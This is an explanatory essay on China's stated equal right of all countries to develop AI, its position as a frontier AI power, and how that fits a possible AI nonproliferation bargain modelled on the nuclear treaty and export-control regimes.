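# China's claim of an equal right to develop AI and its interest as a frontier AI power

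## What would an AI nonproliferation bargain ask, and where does China stand in it?

China's government holds that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". The usual wording comes from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a statement of principles. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026), acting with the science ministry, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The 23 include the largest AI models, for which the threshold is two trillion parameters (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves), according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (财新网, 2026). Developers who publish a model for anyone to download would get their licence automatically.

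In an AI nonproliferation bargain, most states would forgo a dangerous AI capability in return for benefits and promises of restraint from the states that keep it. No such agreement exists, and it is hard to imagine one without China, because in 2026 China and the United States are the only frontier holders, meaning states whose companies train models at or near the frontier. A country can defend every state's right to develop AI and still decline to hand over its own AI. How much those two positions would conflict for China depends on what other states would have to forgo and whether China would be among the states that keep the capability.

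### Building a frontier model, and using one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the ability to train them. A frontier model becomes ordinary within a year, so a state that stops training new models will cease to be a frontier power even if it gives nothing up.

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network whose parameters start out random, and adjusting them slightly to reduce its errors in predicting what comes next. Later rounds reward the model for completing tasks. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The Chinese ministries' October draft uses the same figure, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan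 Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account of China's state broadcaster. Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, since better methods keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take one chip almost 8,000 years. Thirty thousand chips would need a little over three months and, with their servers and cooling, would draw something like 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. This is consistent with the industry estimate, cited by Yuyuan Tantian, that a top model needs tens of thousands of accelerator cards.

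Chips are the hardest part of a large training run to get. A few companies design them, one Taiwanese firm (TSMC) makes most of the best ones, and it depends on machines that only a few suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States can build. This is why export controls on chips have some effect. Electricity takes money and time to supply, but many countries have enough or could get it. Data and skilled people are harder to restrict. Much of the data is public text, and the engineers who can keep such a run from failing work for a small number of companies but can change jobs and countries.

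Using a model takes much less, and there are two ways to go about it.

With service access, people use a model over the internet through an app, a website or an API (a channel through which one program calls another), while the provider keeps the model's weights, or parameters. The user needs almost no hardware. The provider can refuse a request, raise the price, or cut off a customer or a whole country. A competitor can still copy some of a model's capability by collecting its answers and training a cheaper model on them, which is called distillation.

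Open weights are the other way. The developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. The hardware requirement can be large. The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) described it in *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) as the world's largest open model, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Most governments could easily obtain that many chips, though most households could not. It is roughly a thousandth of the number in the training example above.

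Open weights can spread a dangerous ability in a way that service access does not, because the developer cannot take them back and users can strip out the safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a tracking page from a research group that measures trends in AI, lists an October 2026 test in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. But open weights do not pass on the ability to train the next model. A country that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines has a very good model but still depends on Moonshot, or a similar developer, for a better one.

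The Chinese ministries' October proposal draws the line in about the same place. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it would count installing a model abroad as an export if the model contains restricted technology, but not serving that model to foreigners through an API, website or app.

### The nuclear pattern

The model for a bargain of this kind is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet that definition: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Under Articles I and II, these five may not pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them, and the remaining parties may not receive or make them.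 Under Article III, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that the states without weapons keep their nuclear material in civilian use.

States that gave up the option of nuclear weapons received two promises in return. Article IV preserves an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties that can help others develop it to do so. Article VI commits every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Nearly every state joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The five still have their weapons, and states that gave up the option have complained about this for decades.

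An AI version would look something like this:

| Part of the bargain | Nuclear treaty | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised holders | Five states that tested before 1967 | The United States and China |
| States that forgo | Make no weapons, accept inspection | Train no frontier models, accept checks on large data centres |
| Benefits | Help with civilian nuclear energy | Service access, some open weights, hardware and training for local use |
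| Restraint by the holders | Good-faith talks on disarmament | Limits on what they train and release, with some way to check |

An AI bargain would keep the nuclear bargain's split between holders and other states and its exchange of benefits for abstention, but probably not its goal of disarmament. A nuclear power could dismantle every warhead and still sell reactors, whereas with AI the benefit and the danger come from the same model. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software for engineers to fix can also find it for an attacker. A holder that gave up frontier AI would therefore have much less to offer the states that had abstained. Those states could reasonably ask holders for restraint instead, such as a cap on certain training runs or outside testing before release.

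There is also no obvious counterpart to the 1967 date. If negotiators fix the line at an amount of compute, cheaper chips and better methods will let more states reach it each year, and what those states give up by stopping there will keep growing. Negotiators could instead peg the line to the frontier, say a year behind the best model. Other states could then keep advancing but never catch up, so the ranking on the day of signature would become permanent. Most countries would give up little in the near term, because they could not train a frontier model anyway. The burden would fall on states that do not train such models now but could try to.

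Inspection may be easier than in the nuclear case, at least in one respect. Yuyuan Tantian argues that testing a model for dangerous abilities takes far fewer resources than training one, and that open weights let research institutes and governments around the world reproduce each other's safety findings. It concludes that technological leaders are not the only ones who can judge risk. That seems right for models whose weights are public, but outsiders can test a closed model only as far as its developer allows, and the most capable models are closed. States that abstained would therefore need a right of access written into the agreement, and only the holders could grant it.

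### "Small yard, high fence"

The United States already practises technology denial, which means using export controls, sanctions or exclusive supplier groups to keep a technology from another state. China is the main target. Biden administration officials called their approach a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small set of strategic technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. Chinese officials use the phrase to criticise the policy.

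The central US rule on chip exports took effect on 7 October 2022, and Token Runner's online explainer *Beijing's Turn* (2026) presents China's proposal of October 2026 as the reply to it. The rule required companies to get a licence, which officials would normally refuse, before selling China either chips above set levels of speed and chip-to-chip bandwidth or the equipment to make advanced chips. Nvidia then designed versions for China with slower links between chips, and on 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the limits to cover those too. The next day, Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. International Business Times highlighted the foreign ministry's call to oppose groups that "obstruct" other countries' AI development.

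Washington has since moved both to tighten and to loosen its export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a framework that would have limited exports of advanced chips and some model weights by destination, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a strong chip but a generation behind the company's best, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The controls on cutting-edge chips were still in place in October 2026. The Reuters report that AsiaOne carried that month said they were helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but that Chinese companies were finding workarounds.

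### China's place in late 2026

American companies, led by Anthropic and OpenAI, have the best models. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag of open models behind closed ones is a first estimate of how far China trails.

Estimates of the gap range from about four months to about ten. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on its index, which combines many tests into one score. The average difference in score was about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis using 17 tests, estimated a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private figure deserves some weight because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident,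 which can inflate their models' scores.

All of these figures compare open models with closed ones, which only roughly compares China with the United States. The leading open models are Chinese, so China's best released model is no further behind than they are, and it may be closer if a Chinese company offers a better model without publishing the weights. Both American and Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, which make the gap harder to estimate. Reuters reported in July 2026, according to AsiaOne, that the authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones. On this evidence, it is hard to be more precise than saying that China is some months behind.

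China is weaker on compute because US controls limit its companies' access to the cutting-edge American chips that frontier training needs, as AsiaOne notes. Those companies still stay within months of the leaders, perhaps partly because followers can read published methods, distil stronger models and skip the experiments that failed. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, reported in June that lower costs and eager investors were also helping Chinese developers move towards ever larger models despite the US restrictions. If following is that much cheaper than leading, it could be cheaper for other countries too, and China's lead over new entrants may be less secure than its models suggest.

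China is therefore both a holder of frontier AI and a target of denial. For Kenya or Brazil, it is one of two countries that can supply a frontier model, and an agreement that froze the present ranking would put it on the privileged side. Officials in Washington, however, count it among the states that should not have the best chips. The same agreement could fix China in second place, and a limit on compute would bind its companies differently from American ones, which can buy the best chips. Yuyuan Tantian comes close to saying this outright. The account told its readers that China was mostly on the defensive against technology blockades in the past, but now that it is reaching the frontier in more and more fields, it has the new problem of managing the technology it has.

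## What does China say all countries are entitled to?

Whether China's equal-right claim conflicts with an AI nonproliferation bargain depends largely on whether the right is to use AI or to develop it. A country uses AI when it runs or rents a foreign model and develops AI when it trains its own. A universal right to use AI would fit the bargain rather well, since abstaining states would give up only frontier training. A universal right to develop AI would be a problem if it covers frontier models, unless states can agree to give it up.

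A right to develop AI could also place weaker or stronger duties on other states. The weakest duty would be not to forbid a country to train a model. A stronger one would also bar them from obstructing the country's work, for example by refusing to sell it chips, and the strongest would require them to help. Nobody forbids Kenya to train a frontier model, but it lacks the money, chips and engineers, so only a right to receive help would change much for it. China has the money and engineers but cannot freely buy the best chips, so it would gain most from a rule against obstruction.

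### The 2023 wording, in English and in Chinese

China makes the claim most fully in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and its later texts offer countries less. In the Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It calls on countries to share AI knowledge and release AI technology as open source. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It also asks for assistance and a bigger voice for developing countries, and for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" in AI development and governance.

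The official English version says all countries "should have" equal rights, which could be read as a proposal. In the Chinese original, the ministry asserts an existing right: 都有平等发展和利用人工智能的权利, roughly "all have the right to develop and use AI on an equal footing".

The Chinese text is weaker than the English on obstruction. In Chinese, the ministry opposes "maliciously" (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI development and "maliciously" cutting the global supply chain, but the English omits the adverb both times. A government that restricts exports because it fears misuse can say it has no malicious intent. Beijing could say this about its own export proposal of October 2026, and Washington could say it about its chip controls, so the clause settles little between them without some way to judge motives.

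The Chinese verb for "develop", 发展, is also broader than it looks in translation. It is the ordinary word for economic and social development, and it appears in the Chinese term for a developing country. When the ministry means research and engineering, it writes 研发 ("R&D"), as in the sentence on military AI and in its demands on the organisations that build AI systems. A country can 发展 its AI by building data centres, teaching engineers and using foreign models in its factories. Training a frontier model would surely count too, but 发展 would be an odd choice for anyone who wanted to establish a right to build frontier models in particular, and the Initiative never mentions such models.

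### What the United Nations accepted

China took a version of the claim to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by consensus on 1 July 2024 as resolution 78/311. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024) says that member states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing, deploying and using AI. This is more explicit than the Initiative about building AI, because it names design and development separately. But an opportunity is less than a right, and the sentence is in the preamble, which gives the Assembly's reasons, rather than in the numbered paragraphs that ask states to act. The opportunity is also conditional on respect for intellectual property.

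The resolution's numbered paragraphs are mostly about help. The Assembly encourages developed countries, and developing countries able to do so, to share knowledge, train people and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". A government or company with a frontier model can therefore refuse to hand it over and still comply. Paragraph 6 calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", the closest the resolution comes to a rule against obstruction. The whole resolution covers only civilian AI.

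The resolution is not binding, but the United States supported it and 143 states co-sponsored it, so it is the best evidence of what other governments will accept from China on this subject. It is not clear who wanted the weaker word, "opportunities". China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) paraphrases China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, as still calling for cooperation on "developing and using AI technology equally" when he introduced the draft. That is close to the Chinese wording of 2023, which suggests that Beijing accepted "opportunities" to reach consensus, without changing its mind.

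### Plans and speeches from 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan "for Good and for All" at a UN meeting. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, Wang (2024) promised ten actions covering infrastructure, industry, training, data and safety. Several open with some form of "China is ready to", so they are offers and create no entitlement. One is to cooperate on the research and development of AI models, so the plan still included building AI. Wang also repeated the formula of equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries, and insisted that AI must not become "a tool for maintaining hegemony".

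Ten months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the government issued a broader 13-point text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Its fourth point supports countries in developing AI "in line with their national conditions" and would help the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". The phrase "national conditions" could express respect for each country's choices, or it could politely suggest that small countries should limit their AI ambitions. The plan mentions the rights of patent holders, women and children, but no right of states to AI. It is milder than the Initiative on obstruction, saying that countries should "reduce and remove technology barriers" without blaming anyone for them.

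In the fifth point of the plan, the ministry calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". It does not define the term, but it evidently thinks that some AI technology is sensitive and need not be shared openly. The plan came 15 months before China proposed export controls on its largest models.

Premier Li Qiang's speech to the same conference was mainly about who makes the rules for AI, and it offered other countries a say in them. According to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*, Li urged countries to build a global framework with widely accepted rules, and proposed the cooperation organisation that became WAICO in July 2026.

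China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025) in September 2025. The initiative is almost entirely about applying AI, with states receiving help to adopt it and their citizens receiving the benefits. Its five campaigns cover public well-being, technological advancement, industry, culture and talent. The technological advancement campaign is about using AI to speed up research in other sciences, rather than about building AI. The talent campaign is meant to help all countries "understand, accept and apply AI".

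*More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, a June 2026 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, also refers to equal rights, but to take part in governing AI and share in what it produces. It says countries should pursue AI governance in a spirit of "openness, shared outcomes, and equal rights". Its passages on AI do not include a right to develop it. Its language on obstruction is the harshest of any of the texts. It says some countries build "small yards with high walls" and have overstretched the concept of national security "to suppress and contain" other countries' economic and technological progress.

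A month later, Xi Jinping opened the 2026 conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) encouraged open source and sharing, called for a global framework based on consensus, and asked countries to help the Global South with "capacity building" to prevent a "new historical injustice in AI". He also announced training places and other aid. The speech does not mention a right to develop or use AI. The omission is also in the full Chinese text, which contains neither the word for a right (权利) nor the word for equal (平等). "Equitable" in the English title translates 合理, which means reasonable.

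| Text | Key words | What it gives, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | "equal rights to develop and use AI" | All countries: a right to develop and to use AI, and freedom from obstruction. Developing countries: help and more say |
| UN resolution 78/311, July 2024 | "should enjoy equal opportunities" | Member states: opportunity to develop and use AI, and a fair business environment. Developing countries: help on agreed terms |
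| AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, September 2024 | "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules" | Developing countries: Chinese help, including joint work on models |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | "truly accessing and utilizing AI" | Global South: support for AI that suits local conditions, and help in using it |
| Li Qiang's speech, July 2025 | Widely accepted global rules (paraphrase) | All countries: a voice in rule-making |
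| AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, September 2025 | "understand, accept and apply AI" | All countries: help in applying AI |
| White paper on global governance, June 2026 | "openness, shared outcomes, and equal rights" | All countries: a voice, a share of the benefits and freedom from obstruction |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | "capacity building" | Global South: help. All countries: a part in a framework based on consensus |

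### Has the emphasis moved from developing to using?

The table appears to show a change, but part of it comes from comparing different kinds of document. An initiative about applying AI will naturally contain the word "apply", and a capacity-building plan will be about capacity. A fairer comparison uses the three general statements on AI governance: the 2023 Initiative, the 2025 Action Plan and Xi's 2026 speech. The change is still visible in these. The 2023 Initiative says all countries have a right to develop AI. Under the 2025 Action Plan, they get support for developing AI that suits their conditions, along with help with access and use. In his 2026 speech, Xi offers capacity-building and does not mention a right.

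Officials have also changed what they want countries to share equally. In 2023 it was the development and use of AI. In 2026 it was the benefits, which a country can share equally without training a model. In May, Fu (2026) said in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that people everywhere should "equally share the digital dividends". In July, the aim in the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) was for the Global South to "benefit equally from AI development".

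The newest official remarks are similar. In September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson said WAICO's purpose was to make AI technologies and services "more accessible" and help countries of the Global South find a path that suits them, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). In late October, another spokesperson again spoke about capacity-building, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). Academics have also adopted this language. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai lists developing countries' needs as affordable technology, local applications, a fair part in governance and the foundations for safety.

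But the government had not shelved the 2023 Initiative. In November 2025, after the Action Plan and the AI+ initiative, China (2025) submitted it to a UN panel on science and technology as its official contribution. Xi also cited it with pride in his speech. The chair's statement from his conference includes "equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries", but in a paragraph on the UN's role in governance. The 2023 wording also covered AI development.

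China's proposals still cover building AI. A July 2026 cooperation plan from China's planning agency includes better access to computing power, which a country could use to train models as well as run them, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, Sun (2026), said in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* that China supports other countries in developing models in their own languages. Such models matter a lot to speakers of languages that the big companies neglect, but a model can serve those speakers well while being far from the frontier.

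China has never withdrawn its claim that all countries have a right to develop AI, but its leaders now rarely put it first. The timing of this shift is only weak evidence that China lost interest in other countries' right to build AI as its own companies approached the frontier. The UN wording softened in 2024, and access and use became more prominent in July 2025, well before China proposed restricting exports of its own models. The texts would have changed in much the same way if China had won its UN resolution and was moving on from principles to programmes.

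### The limits China already accepts

China accepts limits on how countries develop AI. The 2023 Initiative provides for risk-based testing and "tiered and category-based management", in which regulators sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and impose stricter duties on the more dangerous ones. The 2025 Action Plan and the 2026 chair's statement include similar ideas. The tiers classify AI systems and apply to every country in the same way. A nonproliferation bargain would need a tier of systems that most countries agree not to develop, and no Chinese text contains such a proposal.

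Misuse by terrorists is another standing exception. The Initiative calls on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, and the chair's statement adds crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale". This is a familiar argument for nonproliferation, but in AI it is hard to limit to non-state groups, because a government can keep a dangerous open-weight model from terrorists only by keeping it from the public everywhere. Chinese texts have become a little more careful about open source. The Initiative called for it without qualification, while Wang in 2024 and the chair's statement in 2026 both called for open-source communities to be built "in a responsible manner". The statement also respects "the independent choices of enterprises", which would cover a company's choice not to release its weights.

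The chair's statement goes furthest on frontier models. It warns of threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and calls on the world's leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence" and deploy frontier models safely. This amounts to a request for restraint by companies in the two countries with frontier AI, but it includes no numerical limits or way to check compliance.

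The second of Xi's four points was about safety. He said AI should be "secure and controllable" and stay under human control at all times, and that countries should set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In the next sentence, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". The Chinese verb, 泛化, means to generalise or apply too widely, so he is objecting to excess and leaving room for some security limits. He did not explain where the excess begins. From these remarks, it seems to depend on whose security a limit protects and who decided on it. That would allow a limit many countries agree on to keep AI under control, but not one Washington imposes for American security. Beijing would presumably want its own export proposal to be allowed too, but that is harder to justify because its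 ministries also drew it up by themselves.

Near the end of the speech, Xi returned to the danger, saying that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures for preventing loss of control (防范失控). The foreign ministry repeated the passage nearly word for word in September 2026, when a journalist asked about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI down. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) gives the official English, which says countries must "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". The spokesperson neither backed nor rejected a slowdown. He said that no country or company could solve the problem alone, and pointed to the UN as the main channel.

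The way decisions are made may limit such an agreement more than any of these clauses. The 2023 Initiative calls for "consensus-based decision-making" and a gradual approach, and Xi also called for a framework built on consensus. If China means this literally, China or any country that hopes to train a frontier model could block a rule against new entrants.

### An entitlement for everyone, or a complaint about Washington?

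The Initiative's wording can be read as promising every country a right to build frontier AI. It covers all countries, whatever their size or strength, and puts "develop" next to "use". The ministry could have left out "develop" if it had meant only access. The UN resolution also lists design and development as separate stages. Chinese officials have spent three years criticising the idea that a few states should own the technology. In June 2026, a spokesperson said that major countries should not own AI, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). Sun warned in August against letting "a few countries or companies" monopolise AI resources, and an assistant foreign minister gave much the same warning to visitors from 37 countries in September, as Global Times reported. An agreement that reserved frontier training for the United States and China would fit what these officials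 say they oppose.

The other reading is that China was complaining about American controls in universal terms. This reading rests on the Initiative's wording. Exclusive groups, ideological lines, coercive measures and broken supply chains are things the United States and its allies do to China, while most poor countries face other obstacles. The phrase about "social system" protects a communist state more obviously than Kenya or Brazil. The most likely target is the chip controls of 2022. Washington tightened them only one day before the Initiative came out, which was too late for the tightening to have prompted it.

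The best evidence is what China's ambassador, Fu, told reporters on the day of the UN vote. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, he attacked a rule, proposed by the US Treasury ten days earlier, that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He called on Washington to lift its sanctions and said that American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment, which paragraph 6 of his own resolution calls for. Fu was applying a resolution about help for poor countries to China's dispute with the United States.

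The complaint explains the drafting better because it accounts for the choice of targets and for why the supposed right to develop AI has never obliged anyone, including China, to hand over what a frontier model requires. Whatever China's motive, other governments can still quote its universal words and try to hold it to them. They also have some reason of their own to object to being denied technology, since the Biden administration's short-lived export framework would have restricted exports to many countries besides China.

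On either reading, the right to develop AI may be easier to reconcile with a bargain than it seems. A state can agree not to exercise a right, and if it agrees freely and gets something in return, nobody has obstructed that state. China's attacks on monopoly are harder to reconcile with a bargain, because they make no exception for a monopoly that other states have agreed to. An AI bargain with recognised holders would create such a monopoly, and China would be part of it.

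## How has China combined equal rights with nonproliferation in other technologies?

Since 1992 China has been one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a monopoly that most other states have accepted. Over the same period its diplomats have called for both wider access to technology and firm nonproliferation, often in the same document. How they combine the two is probably the best guide to what Beijing would accept in AI.

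### From breaking the nuclear monopoly to joining it

China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964, a little over two years before the cut-off date that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty later set for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. It refused to sign the treaty for more than two decades and denounced it as a way for Washington and Moscow to keep their monopoly. When China joined in March 1992, it did so as a recognized nuclear-weapon state. It kept its weapons but promised not to help other countries get them and to negotiate towards disarmament.

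China still defends its decision to develop nuclear weapons. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), the white paper that sets out its current doctrine, says China had to develop them to deal with threats and "break the existing nuclear monopoly". A state that wanted its own frontier AI today could make the same argument about the United States and China.

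The Chinese government says the nuclear monopoly should be temporary. It wants all five nuclear-weapon states to promise not to keep their weapons permanently and to negotiate a complete ban. The countries with the largest arsenals would cut first, and the others would join the talks "when conditions are ripe". Outside estimates put China's stockpile at about 600 warheads in 2025, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, so China could wait a long time before joining. Meanwhile, it promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and never to use or threaten to use them against states that have none.

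These promises go further than those of the other four holders, but nobody can verify them, and China has been adding warheads quickly. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”* notes that the white paper is Beijing's first statement on nuclear policy since that build-up became public. Rust (2025) warned in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* that the white paper might disappoint readers who wanted more detail about the arsenal.

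China has accepted far more inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same ban to every member, than under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 2024, it had received 701 chemical weapons inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. China's State Council Information Office says no other member has received more. The nuclear treaty does not require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, including China, to accept inspection, and China opens only the civilian nuclear facilities it chooses to offer.

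### The UN resolutions on peaceful uses

China made its case for access in a UN General Assembly resolution, "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". Peaceful uses are civilian uses of technology that could also help someone make weapons. The Assembly adopted the resolution in 2021 and new versions of it in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The 2021 draft was China's first UN proposal on arms control in 30 years, according to *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021).

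*The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the full text of the resolution's first version. In it, the General Assembly first reaffirms that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens peace and that states must meet their obligations to prevent it. It then recognises the "inalienable right of all States" to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. This wording comes from Article IV of the nuclear treaty, where it covers only nuclear energy, so China has extended a nuclear promise to technology in general. The Assembly adds that nonproliferation should not hamper civilian cooperation and that states should not misuse this cooperation to spread weapons.

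The Assembly's requests to states are modest. It urges them to promote cooperation and "not to maintain any restrictions incompatible with the obligations undertaken", so a government that never agreed to sell its best chips can still refuse to. In 2021 the Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views, including examples of undue restrictions.

China has since softened one part of the text and hardened another. Under the 2021 version, nonproliferation control arrangements should be open to all states and not restrict what developing countries need for peaceful purposes. The later version, the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), requires only that the arrangements be "inclusive" and avoid "undue" restrictions. But it adds a complaint about "unilateral coercive measures that violate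 international law" and attempts to impose them through nonproliferation groups. It also affirms "the equal rights of all States in terms of peaceful uses", which is close to China's claim about AI.

One Chinese argument for the resolution would complicate an AI bargain that offers states access in return for abstaining. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024) says the right to peaceful use is "not a byproduct" of meeting nonproliferation obligations, because states need it to realise their right to development. If states have a right to access anyway, the bargain offers them only what they are already entitled to. Abstaining states could then reasonably ask for more, such as restraint by the states that hold the technology or a say in the rules.

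The ministry accepts that "necessary" export controls reduce security risks, and that every state has the sovereign right to control dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods that also have military uses, so it is not demanding unconditional access. But it does not say who decides which controls are necessary.

Support for the resolution has grown, but the opposition has hardly shrunk. In 2021 the draft passed narrowly, with 55 countries against, as Kristin Huang reported in the South China Morning Post. In the 2024 committee vote, 102 countries were in favour, 53 were against and 25 abstained. Chinese officials call the later results an "overwhelming majority", which overstates support from about two-thirds of the countries that voted yes or no. The United States, every member of the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel and others voted no in 2024. Kenya, Brazil, Indonesia,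 Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all voted yes. Leaving aside the United States and China, which already have frontier models, many of the countries best placed to attempt one therefore voted against China's version of a right to technology.

The committee approved the fourth version of the resolution at the end of October 2026, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). That was two weeks after China's ministries proposed their own export controls on AI. The full Assembly had adopted the resolution by 4 December, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun linked it to AI. Yicai reported him as saying that fast progress in AI and other technologies was widening the gap between North and South, and that countries which abused export controls to build a "technology iron curtain" (科技铁幕) had little support.

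### The dispute over supplier groups

Most of the disagreement about the resolution concerns supplier groups, which are informal clubs of exporting countries. Members agree on a list of sensitive goods and on guidelines for selling them, and each government then decides on licences under its own law. China belongs to one of the four main groups.

| Group | What its members control | China's position |
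|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear material, reactors and related equipment | Member since 2004 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, drones and their parts | Outside; applied in 2004, but members did not admit it |
| Australia Group | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | Outside |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics | Outside |

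China objects that a few suppliers write the rules for everyone else. In the working paper, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that all states have an inalienable right to take part in governing export controls, and that "universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements" are the best way to deal with proliferation. It answers an American argument that controls affect less than 1% of world trade by saying that this 1% is the cutting-edge equipment poorer countries need to catch up. The ministry also accuses "a certain country" of wanting to rebuild CoCom, the group Western governments used during the Cold War to keep technology from communist countries, including China.

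Western governments reply that the groups stop weapons programmes. Exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. They formed the Australia Group after Iraq bought ingredients for chemical weapons from ordinary Western companies. When states debated the resolution in 2022, the European Union said the groups kept sensitive materials from "users of concern" and used non-discriminatory criteria that any state could adopt, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports*. Japan argued that strict controls build trust between trading partners, and Canada saw no benefit in a new nonproliferation system.

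The two sides also disagree about whether the controls do any harm. The American delegate said the Secretary-General's report contained no evidence that the controls had held back any country's economy, and that half of the national submissions disputed the resolution's premise. China says the same report lists many specific examples. New Zealand denied that undue restrictions existed and saw no evidence that removing the groups would help development, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's statement on the 2024 vote, *United Nations General Assembly*. Singapore took a middle position, voting for the 2021 text because it considered the text compatible with the existing arrangements, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Singapore’s Explanation of Vote After the Vote on L.55* (2021).

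The Western case seems strong for nuclear material and nerve-gas ingredients, where an open market has already helped governments build weapons. It is weaker for advanced chips. Washington imposed its main chip controls in 2022 on its own authority and then persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment too, so the record of the supplier groups is not much evidence for or against those controls. The European claim that any state can adopt the criteria is less reassuring to China, which applied to join the missile group and was not admitted.

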